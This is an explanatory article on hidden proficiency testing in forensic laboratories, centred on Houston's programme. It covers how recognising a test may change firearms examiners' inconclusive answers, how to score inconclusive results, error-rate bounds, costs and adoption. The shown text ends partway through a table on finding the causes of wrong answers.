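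- Examiners caught many of the early tests. If the section's practice changed between 2015 and 2021, recognised and unrecognised cases would differ for that reason too. It introduced a new policy for resolving disagreements in 2018, for instance.

An examiner might also struggle with a comparison, call it inconclusive and only then wonder whether it was a test, in which case the suspicion could not have affected the result.

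Each answer was also the agreed conclusion of two examiners. If only one of them recognised the test, the other's influence would tend to make any effect of recognition look smaller than it is. Unreported suspicions would do the same, because cases in which an examiner suspected a test but didn't say so count as unrecognised.

Neuman and colleagues had earlier found that neither the examiner nor the intended difficulty of a case had a statistically significant effect on how often the answer was inconclusive. This weakens the alternative explanations a little, but with so few cases, their test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

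Houston already has some of the material for a better check in the real cases that examiners mistook for tests and paid a dollar for. If examiners also called a larger share of those comparisons inconclusive than they do in ordinary cases, their belief that they were being tested would be a more likely cause than some peculiarity of mock evidence. However, the difficulty of a comparison could still cause both the suspicion and the inconclusive answer.

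### The dispute over the 2025 study

Max Guyll, a psychologist who led one of the cartridge-case studies, told Undark that several issues prevent anyone from drawing firm conclusions from the Houston data. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said the paper quoted his testimony without important context. He also called it a mistake to compare tests in one laboratory with national studies that draw on many agencies and follow a set protocol. Neither would discuss the details on the record.

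Weller's second point limits how far the result extends, but it does not explain why examiners in one laboratory answered differently in recognised and unrecognised tests. Stout, a co-author, conceded much the same limit, telling Undark that the tests existed for quality control and that such a small group might not represent the roughly 900 firearms examiners he estimates work nationwide.

Jeff Kukucka, a legal psychologist at Towson University who did not take part in the study, said the result "should be entirely uncontroversial", because researchers have long known that observation changes behaviour. That general knowledge makes an effect likely in firearms work, but it does not establish the size of the effect, which someone correcting an error rate would need to know.

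In March 2026 Undark reported that the journal had opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. The journal's editor-in-chief, Michael Peat, confirmed the investigation but did not say what the concerns were. Scurich said the criticisms he expected did not amount to much, and he did not answer a question about the investigation. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published outcome, correction or retraction, and no detailed critique by Guyll or Weller. The investigation is a reason to treat the 43.5% figure with caution, though it is not a finding of error.

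### What the result would mean for volunteer studies

Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked with Scurich, drew the most sweeping conclusion, writing to the journal that the Houston data refute the whole enterprise of black-box studies as conducted so far. His letter was probably *Black-box studies do not reflect decisions and errors in casework*, published in May 2025.

His argument works if examiners who are unaware of a test give more definite answers and get some of the extra ones wrong. In the FBI/Ames bullet study, examiners called 65% of different-source pairs inconclusive and wrongly matched 0.7%. If awareness of the test had inflated the inconclusive share by 43.5%, unaware examiners would have called about 45% of the pairs inconclusive and given definite answers on another 20%.

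| How often the extra answers are wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| As often as the definite answers in the study (2%) | 1.1% |
| One time in ten | 2.7% |

Examiners would presumably find the extra pairs harder than the ones they were willing to decide under observation, so the second row is plausible. Both rows rest on the assumption that the Houston ratio applies to volunteers across the country, which Weller rejects.

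The Houston examiners, though, made no false identifications or false eliminations in any of the 51 cases, whether or not they recognised the test. On this evidence, examiners who are unaware of the test decide more often and are still right. But the Houston examiners gave only 37 definite answers on different-source pairs. If one such answer in 20 were wrong, they would still have about a 15% chance of getting all 37 right. The data therefore neither support Dror's claim about errors nor rule it out. They do support the narrower claim that inconclusive rates in volunteer studies may be a poor guide to how often examiners decline to answer in casework.

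### Telling some examiners, by lot

A laboratory could find out whether knowing that a case is a test changes how examiners work by telling them so in a randomly chosen half of its mock cases. It would have to tell the second examiner too. Random selection would then determine who knew and balance the difficulty of the items between the two groups.

The laboratory would need about 130 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in inconclusive answers from 40% to 57%. Comparisons within a firearms case are not independent. If the correlation between them were 0.2, an assumed value, the laboratory would need about 400 comparisons in each group, or about 36 cases. At Houston's target of one mock firearms case a month, completing both groups would take six years.

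The latent print section, with ten mock cases a month and fewer prints in each, could reach a comparable number in a little over a year. Fingerprint examiners may not react as firearms examiners do, but they can also decline to decide by calling a print inconclusive or of no value.

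## Scoring the answers and estimating an error rate

Drug cases are simple to score because the laboratory knows the true answer to a mock case. Hundl and colleagues explain that a case passes if the analyst reports the substance that the quality division expected. Firearms cases are harder because examiners answer "inconclusive" in a large share of comparisons, and the laboratory has to decide how to count that answer. Depending on the choice, the same Houston results give an error rate of 0% or 42.5%.

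### Houston's rule for firearms

At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a firearms result is *satisfactory* if it matches the true answer or is otherwise technically sound. In practice, the second case means an inconclusive answer about items too poorly marked to support a firm one. Managers of the firearms section look at the items before submission to decide what result to expect, and they review the finished case. Identifying items from different guns as a match, or eliminating items from the same gun, is never satisfactory. Researchers call these results *hard errors*.

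A manager could reject an inconclusive answer as unjustified, but Neuman and colleagues report that managers accepted all 225 inconclusive answers in the first 51 mock cases.

The argument for the rule is that some bullets cannot be matched by anyone. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), a study of firearms examiners, describes the marks from any one shot as partly random, because metal, wear, fouling and damage all vary. It calls "inconclusive" the proper answer when the marks are too poor. Neuman and colleagues add that examiners might make mistakes if they had to choose between identification and elimination. They compare the inconclusive answer to a detection limit in toxicology, the concentration below which an instrument cannot reliably find a drug.

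The comparison is only partly apt, because a toxicology laboratory measures its detection limit in advance and applies it to every sample, while each firearms examiner decides how much agreement is enough. In the FBI/Ames study, a second examiner later compared the same bullets. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint* (2024), which reproduces the results, the two examiners gave the same answer in 62% of 2,778 comparisons. When the bullets came from one gun and the first examiner had answered "inconclusive", the second called them a match 45% of the time and answered "inconclusive" about equally often.

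One Houston case shows how the rule works when examiners disagree. The primary examiner called a comparison of two bullets inconclusive, while the second examiner correctly identified them as coming from the same gun. They looked at the bullets together, agreed that the damage was too great, and reported "inconclusive". The section manager reviewed the bullets, found them stretched and distorted, and accepted the result. The decision was cautious and perhaps right, but the score does not show that the second examiner had first reached the correct answer.

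The reviewing manager also knows the true answer and the examiner's answer, and works in the same section as the examiner. Neuman and colleagues accept that an unexpected inconclusive answer needs to be examined because it could indicate "a form of error in the analytical process". An outside examiner who saw only the bullets would be a more convincing judge of whether they could support a firm answer.

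### What the firearms examiners got right

Neuman and colleagues covered cases that examiners reported between December 2015 and June 2021. The counts below follow from their totals for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | True source | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Hard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | Same gun | 192 | 83 | 109 (57%) | 0 |
| Bullets | Different guns | 72 | 13 | 59 (82%) | 0 |
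| Cartridge cases | Same gun | 194 | 184 | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| Cartridge cases | Different guns | 71 | 24 | 47 (66%) | 0 |
| **Both** | **Same gun** | **386** | **267** | **119 (31%)** | **0** |
| **Both** | **Different guns** | **143** | **37** | **106 (74%)** | **0** |

The published inconclusive rate is 40.3%, or 225 of 558 answers. The 558 include 29 items, mostly fragments, that managers had submitted as impossible to compare. Examiners correctly set all 29 aside, but these items could never have led to an identification or an elimination. Without them, the inconclusive rate is 42.5%, or 225 of 529.

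Examiners did much better with cartridge cases than with bullets from the same gun. More parts of the gun mark a cartridge case than a bullet. The brand of ammunition is also usually visible on a cartridge case, so the examiner can make test fires with the same brand.

Eliminations were rare for both. An elimination means that, in the examiner's opinion, one gun could not have fired both items, and Neuman and colleagues consider this harder to establish than a match. If two guns share their class characteristics, an examiner who finds little agreement between the marks has to consider whether different ammunition, damage or wear could explain it. All 13 correct eliminations of bullets rested on class characteristics. Nobody in five and a half years eliminated a mock bullet on its fine marks alone, so these results give almost no evidence of how well examiners could do so.

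Each result is the agreed conclusion of two examiners, so the absence of hard errors doesn't show how accurate an examiner working alone would be. The results also mix hidden and exposed tests because, according to the Texas commission, examiners had recognised about a fifth of the comparisons as parts of a test.

### Three ways to count an inconclusive answer

Neuman and colleagues do not state a false positive or false negative rate. Calculating either from their figures requires first deciding how to treat the inconclusive answers.

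| Inconclusive answers | Same gun | Different guns | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in the total, but not as errors | 0 of 386 | 0 of 143 | 0% |
| Counted as errors | 119 of 386 (31%) | 106 of 143 (74%) | 42.5% |
| Left out | 0 of 267 | 0 of 37 | 0% |

Firearms studies usually do not count inconclusive answers as errors, and AFTE, the examiners' association, has historically taken the same position. Defenders of this practice say that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has made no claim that could be false. Critics reply that this scoring still rewards the answer. Jeff Kukucka made this objection to a study of handwriting examiners that had classed inconclusive answers as neither correct nor incorrect. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) responded that the rates of correct decisions did not count such answers as correct either.

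Both points hold for the Houston data. The 106 inconclusive answers on different guns enlarge the total used to calculate the false positive rate, which makes a low rate easier to achieve. They also lower the rate of correct eliminations to 26%. A court gets a fair picture if it hears both rates, since the false positive rate alone is flattering.

*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which an examiner who answers "inconclusive" every time has false positive and false negative rates of 0%, the same as an examiner who gets everything right. The Texas commission had found something similar in an earlier proficiency-testing policy at Fort Worth's police laboratory, which has since changed the policy. The commission considered a method that encourages examiners to default to "inconclusive" useless.

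An "inconclusive" answer can also hide a missed match. *The Neglected Error* (2024) points out that the false negative rate falls when an examiner reports "inconclusive" instead of wrongly eliminating a gun, whether or not the marks justified that answer.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology preferred to leave out inconclusive answers and calculate error rates from definite answers only. This fits a trial at which an examiner testifies to a match, because the court wants to know how often firm answers are wrong. Leaving out inconclusive answers raised the false positive rate on the three hard bullets in the 2023 commercial test from 19% to 37%. In Houston the rate stays at zero, but it is based on 37 comparisons instead of 143. Scurich and Albright object that dropping answers according to difficulty biases any measure of skill. An examiner can remove a hard item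 from the calculation by calling it inconclusive.

Every pair of bullets has a true answer, and on a strict view any other answer, including "inconclusive", is an error. By that standard, 68% of the answers on the three hard bullets in the 2023 test were wrong. Few researchers want to apply it to every item. In 2020, Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed counting an inconclusive answer as an error only if a panel of independent experts or the majority of participants judged the evidence good enough to decide. Two statisticians, Dorfman and Valliant, argued in 2022 that inconclusive answers have to count as potential errors until someone can measure objectively whether the marks were sufficient.

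AFTE has since moved a little towards this view. Its committee on the 2023 test wrote that laboratories should not always accept inconclusive results without question, and should take corrective action when one is inappropriate. Scurich and Albright complain that the committee gave no criteria for identifying inappropriate ones.

Majority opinion is a weak substitute for criteria. In the FBI/Ames study, when the bullets came from different guns and the first examiner eliminated them, the second answered "inconclusive" 61% of the time. A small panel of such examiners might judge the same elimination correct one month and overconfident the next. Swofford and colleagues also object on principle that a panel measures whether examiners agree, and examiners can all agree on something false.

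Swofford and colleagues separate two questions. *Method performance* is how well a method tells same-source pairs from different-source pairs, and an inconclusive answer counts as neither correct nor incorrect. *Method conformance* is whether the examiner followed the laboratory's procedure, and here an inconclusive answer can be appropriate or inappropriate. Houston's "technically sound" is a judgement of conformance, but the written standard requires "sufficient" agreement without defining how much, so a manager has little to check the answer against. Swofford and colleagues think a laboratory without detailed written procedures probably can't show that its results come from a reliable method.

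The confidence ratings that Scurich and Albright recommend draw on signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to commit to an answer. *How to make better forensic decisions* uses the same theory to criticise the inconclusive option. With ratings, a tester could see whether an undecided examiner was leaning the right way. A laboratory that wanted ratings from hidden tests would have to collect them in real cases too, because a form used only for mock cases would reveal which cases were tests.

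### What Texas wants courts to see

In 2024 the Texas Forensic Science Commission, which accredits the state's crime laboratories, reported on a complaint made on behalf of Nanon Williams, whom a jury convicted of murder in 1995. A Houston police examiner had testified that a bullet from the victim's body was .25 calibre, like Williams's gun. Later testing showed that the bullet was a .22 from another man's pistol.

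The commission declined to choose among the three ways of counting. It adopted Swofford and colleagues' proposal that courts should see how often examiners reach each conclusion for each true state. Its first example was Houston's hidden tests.

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Different guns | 0% | 74% | 26% |

A footnote to the table gives 365 same-gun comparisons where Neuman and colleagues have 386, but the percentages follow from the correct number.

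This is the best available treatment, because anyone who knows the number of comparisons can calculate the other error rates from the table. It also shows, as all three simpler methods do not, that Houston's examiners answered "inconclusive" 2.4 times as often for different guns as for the same gun. So here, as in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, an inconclusive answer is mild evidence that two guns were involved.

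Inconclusive answers about bullets were only 1.4 times as common when the guns were different as when they were the same. For cartridge cases they were about 13 times as common, because examiners matched nearly every pair from the same gun. A Houston defendant whose gun produced an inconclusive result on cartridge cases can therefore argue that the result is some evidence of a different gun, although the laboratory's report would not include this point. The figure of 13 is rough, because it depends on only ten inconclusive answers about cartridge cases from the same gun, and the managers chose which guns to use.

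The commission also asks laboratories for a second table showing how often two of their examiners reach the same conclusion about the same evidence. The first table describes the average examiner. If colleagues often disagree, that average may be a poor guide to the examiner who is testifying.

The commission considers hidden tests "by far the best approach" to filling in the first table, but does not require them, because it believes only Houston currently has the resources to run them for firearms. Other laboratories may use different data if the tests follow the method their examiners use in casework. The commission also warns examiners not to present Houston's zeros as a 0% error rate.

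### The fingerprint results

Houston's fingerprint examiners appeared to do worse, reaching the correct conclusion on 51% of the 376 mock prints in Gardner, Neuman and Kelley's study of print quality. However, most of the failures happened in the database search, before an examiner had anything to compare. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that the CSAFE researchers presented.

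| | Linked to the true source | No association reported | Not searched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source in the database | 124 | 154 | 24 | 302 |
| Source not in the database | 0 | 68 | 6 | 74 |

Examiners linked no print to the wrong person. They reported no association for 154 prints whose source was in the database, which CSAFE calls false negatives. But in 152 of these cases, the search software had not listed the true source as a candidate, so the examiner never saw the matching print. When the true source was on the list, examiners found it 124 times out of 126, a miss rate of 1.6%. With so few misses, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

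The distinction hardly matters to the police, because more than half of the people whose prints were on file went unidentified, but it matters a great deal to a laboratory that wants to fix the problem. If the lists had stayed the same, retraining the examiners would have recovered at most two of the 154 prints. An announced test that hands the examiner two prints to compare would have missed the weakness, because it leaves out the search.

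The true source appeared on the list in 41.7% of searches, compared with the 53.4% that CSAFE says would be expected from the quality of the prints. The researchers mention poor prints, the limits of the search algorithm and examiner error as possible reasons for a missed association, but do not say how much each contributed.

Results also depended on how clear the print was.

| Quality | Prints | Correct | Source on file but not found | Inconclusive |
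|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 133 | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Bad | 114 | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| Ugly | 126 | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

CSAFE's summary mistakenly describes ugly prints as 370% more likely than good ones to lead to incorrect conclusions. In the conference abstract by the same researchers, ugly prints are 3.71 times as likely to lead to *inconclusive* results, which fits the last column of the table. Examiners failed to find a source on file about 1.9 times as often for ugly prints as for good ones.

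The mock prints were also far more likely to be usable than ordinary ones. Examiners judged 92% of them good enough to search and fewer than 2% of no value. In Houston's real casework in 2018, they judged 45% good enough to search and more than half of no value. Part of the gap exists because the study covered only images that examiners had labelled as latent prints. Even so, these tests are a poor measure of how well examiners sort usable prints from useless ones.

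### What zero errors can show

Suppose an examiner's true error rate is *p* and each comparison is an independent trial. The chance of making no errors in *n* comparisons is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually report the highest value of *p* at which an error-free run would still happen 5% of the time. To find this 95% upper limit, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

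A handy approximation is 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. The formula gives these limits for the Houston results:

| Error-free results | Number | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Different guns, all comparisons | 143 | 2.1% |
| Different guns, definite answers only | 37 | 7.8% |
| Same gun, all comparisons | 386 | 0.8% |
| Same gun, definite answers only | 267 | 1.1% |
| Latent prints searched without the true source on the list | 220 | 1.4% |

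The first two rows cover false positives, which can lead to the conviction of an innocent person. The data are compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 1 in 48 if inconclusive answers stay in the total, or 1 in 13 if only definite answers count. These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But the tests don't prove that Houston's examiners wrongly match different guns less than 1% of the time.

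Even counting only the 37 definite answers overstates the evidence about judgement, because the 13 bullet eliminations rested on class characteristics, which are close to plain measurements. At most 24 eliminations could have depended on fine marks, and with 0 errors in 24, the upper limit on the error rate is 11.7%.

The fingerprint examiners' record on false identifications is more informative. In 220 searches, the software offered only wrong candidates, and the examiners rejected all of them. The Mayfield error arose in the same situation, but Houston's examiners were searching a local database, which is less likely than the FBI's to contain a stranger's print that closely resembles the evidence.

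The same formula, turned around, tells a laboratory how many tests it needs. To show that the error rate is below 1%, *n* has to be large enough for 0.99ⁿ to fall below 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 comparisons

Houston's firearms section completed 143 different-gun comparisons in five and a half years, or 26 a year. At that pace, it would need about eleven and a half years to complete 299 with no false identifications. One false identification would raise the requirement to 473 comparisons, or 18 years. If only definite answers counted, reaching 299 would take about 44 years.

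If half of the comparisons involved different guns, instead of about a quarter, the section would reach 299 in about six years.

### Why comparisons within one case are not separate tests

The comparisons all came from only 51 cases, but these calculations treat each one as independent, as if it involved a different gun and a different examiner.

A case with three bullets from each of two pistols of the same model yields nine different-gun pairs. If the two barrels share marks left by the same worn tool, an examiner who mistakes those marks for ones unique to a single gun could wrongly match all nine pairs, while one who notices the problem could get all nine right. Either way, the laboratory has learned about one pair of guns and one examination. The answers also depend on each other, because an examiner who has matched bullet 1 to bullet 2 and bullet 2 to bullet 3 can hardly conclude that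 bullets 1 and 3 came from different guns.

A few cases can supply a large share of the inconclusive answers. One examiner was the primary examiner in only two of the 51 cases, but those two cases produced 62 comparisons and 50 of the 225 inconclusive answers. An unusual gun in either case could have moved the laboratory's overall inconclusive rate by several percentage points.

Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size. If comparisons come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between results in the same group is *ρ*, then

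effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With about 11 comparisons per case and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 3. The 143 different-gun comparisons would then count as about 48 independent ones, and the upper limit on the false positive rate would rise from 2.1% to 6.1%. The section would need about 900 comparisons to equal 299 independent ones, which would take 34 years at its present pace. If the correlation were 1, each group would count as a single trial. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that one item can appear in several comparisons, but they do not publish results case by case, so outsiders cannot calculate the real correlation.

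Scoring whole cases is simpler. None of the 51 cases contained a hard error, so the upper limit on the share of cases with one is 5.7%. Cases are much closer to independent than comparisons are, though 11 examiners did all the work. For a cleaner estimate, a laboratory could submit more small cases, each with one well-chosen pair of guns, but it would have to keep some large ones so that examiners couldn't recognize mock cases by their size.

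The correction weakens the Houston evidence, but that evidence still has some value. Examiners identified 69% of same-gun pairs. Even if they would wrongly identify 6.1% of different-gun pairs, an identification would still be about 11 times as likely for a same-gun pair as for a different-gun pair.

### Testing one examiner

A court hears from a particular examiner, and error rates are harder to estimate for one person. An examiner who errs in 2% of cases has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of passing ten tests in a row. One who errs in 10% of cases, which would be alarming, still has a 35% chance of passing all ten. To have a 95% chance of detecting at least one error by the first examiner, the laboratory would need 149 tests.

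At Houston's target of one mock firearms case a month, each of the 11 examiners would be the primary examiner on about one a year. An examiner would need about nine years to complete ten tests and more than a century to complete 149. In the fingerprint section, where 17 examiners shared a target of ten cases a month in 2018, 149 tests would take each examiner about 21 years. An examiner's error rate could change in that time, or the examiner could retire.

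The tests have also been spread unevenly among examiners. Three of the 11 firearms examiners were the primary examiners for 109 of the 143 different-gun comparisons, and two had none, so the programme cannot show whether those two would wrongly match bullets from different guns. A small programme cannot show that any examiner is accurate, but it can expose one who makes frequent mistakes, and a single hard error is a reason to look closely at that person's real cases.

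None of the 18 Texas participants in the 2023 commercial test wrongly matched any of the three hard bullets, while about 22% of all participants wrongly matched at least one. If the Texans had been a random draw from the whole group, the chance of all 18 avoiding the error would have been 0.78¹⁸, or about 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the Texans also answered "inconclusive" more often, 67% of the time against 49%, so they may have been more cautious. Their rate of correct eliminations was almost the same as everyone else's. The commission wants more data before concluding that Texas examiners do better.

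### Pooling results across laboratories

Neuman and colleagues hope to work with other laboratories, which would give them a wider choice of guns and let several laboratories examine test fires from the same guns. Ten laboratories at Houston's pace would collect 299 different-gun comparisons in about 14 months, or 900 in three and a half years.

The pooled figure would describe the ten laboratories together, and their rules on elimination may differ. Some laboratories allow an elimination based on individual marks only if the police have submitted a gun. A laboratory that never eliminates on individual marks would report more inconclusive answers than the others, even if its examiners were equally skilled. Swofford and colleagues accept pooled data as a guide to one laboratory's work only if all the laboratories use the same method. The Texas Department of Public Safety runs eight of the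 state's 23 accredited firearms laboratories, and those eight would be a natural place to start.

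## Costs, consent and what a failed test sets off

Laboratories can pool results only if several of them run hidden tests, and few in the United States do. The supplies are cheap, but a laboratory also needs staff with time to invent cases, a police force willing to submit them, and managers prepared to learn that a colleague got a test case wrong.

### Testers who do not examine evidence

Houston's quality division reports directly to the laboratory's executives, not to any section head. Hundl and colleagues explain that the people who prepare the tests therefore take no part in the analysis. This helps keep the tests secret, because a drug analyst is less likely to see a mock case being made. It also makes the scoring more credible, since a section head has an obvious reason to excuse a colleague's wrong answer.

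The separation is incomplete in firearms, where the section's own managers make the mock cases and judge the answers. Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020), in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*, explain that an examiner from the discipline would make the most realistic evidence but might also give the test away. To avoid this, firearms examiners at two laboratories could make and score each other's cases. Hundl and colleagues suggest an exchange programme between laboratories, though mainly to save money and gather more data.

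### What the programme costs

Houston also buys announced tests, usually one for each analyst. The table compares what it spent on them in 2018 with the cost of supplies for its hidden tests.

| Section | Supplies for hidden tests | Announced tests |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | $28,901 | $1,765 |
| Seized drugs | $165 | $3,060 |
| DNA and body fluids | $0 | $8,262 |
| Latent prints | $20 | $6,060 |
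| Firearms | $0 | $2,245 |
| Phones and computers | $378 | $2,490 |
| Audio and video | $221 | $4,125 |
| Shared supplies | $334 | not applicable |
| **Total** | **$30,019** | **$28,007** |

The totals fit an estimate by Peter Stout, quoted by Mejia and colleagues, that Houston spends as much on hidden tests as on announced ones. Toxicology accounts for nearly all the hidden-test spending because the laboratory has to buy blood with a known alcohol content. Its first 400 tubes cost about $16,000, or $40 each, and it later switched from two tubes per kit to three. Most other sections use items that staff can make or that the police would otherwise destroy. Drugs were a significant expense before the police began supplying them, and the drug section's supplies cost $5,300 in 2017.

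Hundl and colleagues leave out salaries, arguing that accreditation already requires the laboratory to show that its staff are competent. This is a weak reason, because the announced tests meet that requirement and the hidden ones are additional. Five members of the quality division share the work alongside their other duties, though one person does most of it. Hundl and colleagues conclude that a programme needs at least two people working on it full time.

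Brooks reports that US public crime laboratories spent about $2 billion in 2020 and had 15,620 full-time-equivalent employees, which works out to about $127,000 per employee, including equipment and other running costs. At that rate, those two people would cost roughly $255,000 a year, more than eight times as much as Houston's supplies.

Analysts' time may cost even more. Houston's 2018 targets total 70 mock cases a month, or 840 a year. At the national average of $620 per request, analysing them would cost about $520,000. The extra spending would be lower, because much of a laboratory's budget is fixed, but the analysts could have spent that time on real evidence. At the end of 2020, about 711,000 requests had been waiting more than 30 days at US laboratories. A laboratory that adds 5% more cases without adding staff has to work faster or let its backlog grow.

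### Obstacles that laboratory directors named

In October 2018 CSAFE held a meeting in Pittsburgh for directors and quality managers from seven laboratory systems. The systems ranged from a single laboratory with fewer than 50 employees to a group of seven laboratories with more than 200. Many participants had never run a hidden test. Mejia and colleagues list the obstacles participants raised and the answers from the discussion.

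| Obstacle | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Evidence has to look real | Train the staff who make it, learn from tests that examiners recognise, and share a bank of evidence between laboratories |
| Paperwork has to fit local patterns, such as which officers make only large drug seizures | Quality staff work out the patterns with the police who submit evidence |
| Hidden tests add to the cost of announced ones | Find a senior supporter in the parent agency, buy jointly with other laboratories, and persuade test vendors to sell materials |
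| An outside police agency has to submit the case | Choose an agency that supports the programme and can keep a secret, and put case managers between officers and examiners |
| Quality staff have to keep track of the tests | Use software with a marker that only they can see |
| A test report could go out as a real one | Tell a few people in other units, and perhaps someone in the prosecutor's office |
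| Nobody has agreed what to measure and publish | Let each laboratory decide for now, and ask professional bodies to develop standard measures |
| Examiners have long claimed perfect accuracy, and managers fear the consequences of a failure | Get active support from senior management and treat errors as a chance to improve |

A laboratory can buy suitable software or hire case managers on its own. The shared evidence bank and the vendors' materials were only proposals, and Mejia and colleagues acknowledge that some obstacles had no solution that every laboratory could adopt at once.

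**Police co-operation** is easier to get in Houston than in most places, because one police department supplies most of the evidence. The laboratory needed the department's permission to use its records and evidence systems, and the consent of each officer whose name appears on a request. The Allegheny County laboratory in Pittsburgh receives evidence from more than 100 agencies. If only one of them submitted mock cases, examiners might learn to suspect everything it sent. In some places examiners also consult officers directly, and a friendly officer may hint that a request is a test.

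Examiners cannot consent to a particular test without finding out about it. Houston's analysts at least know the programme exists, since they can win a gift card for spotting a test. At the Harris County Institute of Forensic Sciences, a separate laboratory in the same city, keeping the plans from staff was the biggest challenge, "both logistically and from an ethical standpoint", according to *Navigating Toward a Blind Proficiency Testing and Verification Program* (Pierce, 2017). A laboratory could ease the ethical problem by telling examiners beforehand how many test cases to expect and what will happen if they get one wrong.

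A mock case that passes for a real one can mislead people outside the laboratory. If a report on it reached a prosecutor, the office might open a file on someone who does not exist. Telling more people about the test makes this mistake less likely but a leak more likely, so Mejia and colleagues want as few people as possible to know. Software could reduce the number who need to know by holding every marked report until quality staff release it. A laboratory that counts mock cases in its published figures also makes its output look 5% higher than it is.

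Most US forensic laboratories are small. According to Brooks, 241 of the 326 laboratories and multi-laboratory systems had fewer than 50 employees in 2020. Seventy-two had nine or fewer, with an average staff of about five and an average budget of $943,000. Two full-time testers would be more than a third of a staff that size.

A small laboratory would need fewer mock cases, though. Laboratories of this size spend $600 per request, so that budget covers about 1,570 requests a year, and 5% of those is about 79 mock cases. If two people can handle Houston's 840, then 79 would take about a fifth of one person's time. The real share would be higher, because building relationships with the police and setting up the software take about as long for 79 cases as for 840. Secrecy is the harder problem, since in a staff of five the tester probably knows every examiner well and may do casework too. Several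 small laboratories could share an outside tester.

### Fear of failure

All the participants in Pittsburgh said that hidden testing would need a champion near the top of the organisation. Mejia and colleagues say these are hard to find because most state and local laboratories are run by a law enforcement official or report to one. Scientists tend to be easier to persuade. Scientists or doctors lead both the Houston laboratory and the medical examiner's office that houses the Allegheny County one.

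Directors worry that a court will compel them to hand over a bad test result. Mejia and colleagues point to airlines, which treat a crash in a flight simulator as a chance to learn. The comparison helps explain why a laboratory should want to find errors, but it does not remove the directors' worry. Passengers are not told about a pilot's simulated crash, while a defence lawyer can question an examiner about a failed test in front of a jury, perhaps for years afterwards.

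### What fingerprint examiners think of hidden tests

Gardner and Neuman (2023) surveyed 338 working examiners for *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*. Most did not feel strongly either way about blind testing, but those whose own laboratories used it were significantly more positive. Neuman works on Houston's programme, and so had a stake in the subject.

*How do latent print examiners perceive blind proficiency testing?* (Gardner, Kelley and Neuman, 2022), a conference presentation of the survey, reports that examiners rated the need for the tests at 6.3 on average, on a scale from 0 ("completely unnecessary") to 10 ("absolutely necessary"). They slightly agreed that the tests were a good use of time and that they would be happy to work in a laboratory that had them, but somewhat disagreed that the tests would make examiners more diligent. Many named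 logistics and time as drawbacks, and many named less biased testing and stronger court testimony as benefits. On average, though, they slightly disagreed that the tests would improve their own experience of testifying.

About 15% of examiners said that their laboratory used hidden tests for fingerprint comparison. These examiners rated the tests about one standard deviation higher as a measure of accuracy than other examiners did (*d* = 1.04). If the ratings in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen examiner from a laboratory with hidden tests would rate them higher than a randomly chosen examiner from elsewhere would about 77% of the time.

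Examiners may have come to favour hidden tests after experiencing them. But the laboratories that adopted the tests may have had sympathetic staff already, and examiners who disliked the tests may have left. The group with hidden tests was also small, about 40 people, and some probably worked in the same laboratory. A survey of one laboratory's examiners before and after it introduced hidden tests would be better evidence. Still, the result gives a hesitant director some reason to think that staff can tolerate such a programme.

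### How many laboratories use them

In the 2020 census, the newest national count, 10.6% of laboratories reported using hidden tests, or about 35 of the 326. Brooks reports that about 26% of federal laboratories used them, compared with 15% of municipal, 11% of county and only 1.9% of state laboratories. These shares are based on very small numbers, and all four should be interpreted with caution, according to the census. Even so, 1.9% means about two of the 113 state laboratories and systems, and state laboratories received nearly 60% of all requests that year.

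The census does not show how common hidden tests are in fingerprint work. Neuman, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried to find out by searching the written procedures that accredited laboratories publish online (*Characterizing verification and blind proficiency testing at forensic laboratories*). They had collected 23 sets of procedures by the time of their presentation, which is too few to replace a census, and laboratories that publish their procedures may not be typical.

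The Harris County Institute began its programme in 2015, the same year as the Houston centre. The institute's quality staff worked with police officers and the laboratory's evidence clerks, bought some specimens from vendors, and produced mock cases for every discipline. Pierce says the case-tracking software was hard to adapt and that managers had to decide who should see the results.

Elsewhere, there are more proposals than programmes. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Report of the Ombudsperson* (2024) recommended that the state's crime laboratory look into whether hidden testing was advisable. *Double Blind System Testing*, from ANZPAA, the policing advisory agency for Australia and New Zealand, offers laboratories a model framework. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has run a small, partly hidden firearms testing programme, which Kerkhoff and colleagues reported in 2018.

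Hidden tests are more common where samples are easy to buy. US federal rules require them at laboratories that test government employees for drugs. Mejia and colleagues also describe a 2001 study in which two large state laboratories testing blood for lead made more errors on hidden samples than on announced ones. The researchers suspected that staff took special care with samples they knew were tests.

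### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

When a report on a mock case differs from the expected answer, the laboratory first has to check how it prepared the sample, since every unexpected result in Houston up to 2018 came from a preparation fault. If the sample was sound, the laboratory then checks whether the examiner followed the method. Mejia and colleagues separate innocent slips, poor training and deliberate misconduct, and point out that an examiner can follow a weak method perfectly and still get a wrong answer. The cause determines which real cases may contain the same error.

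| Cause | How the laboratory could tell | Real cases to check |
|---|---|---|
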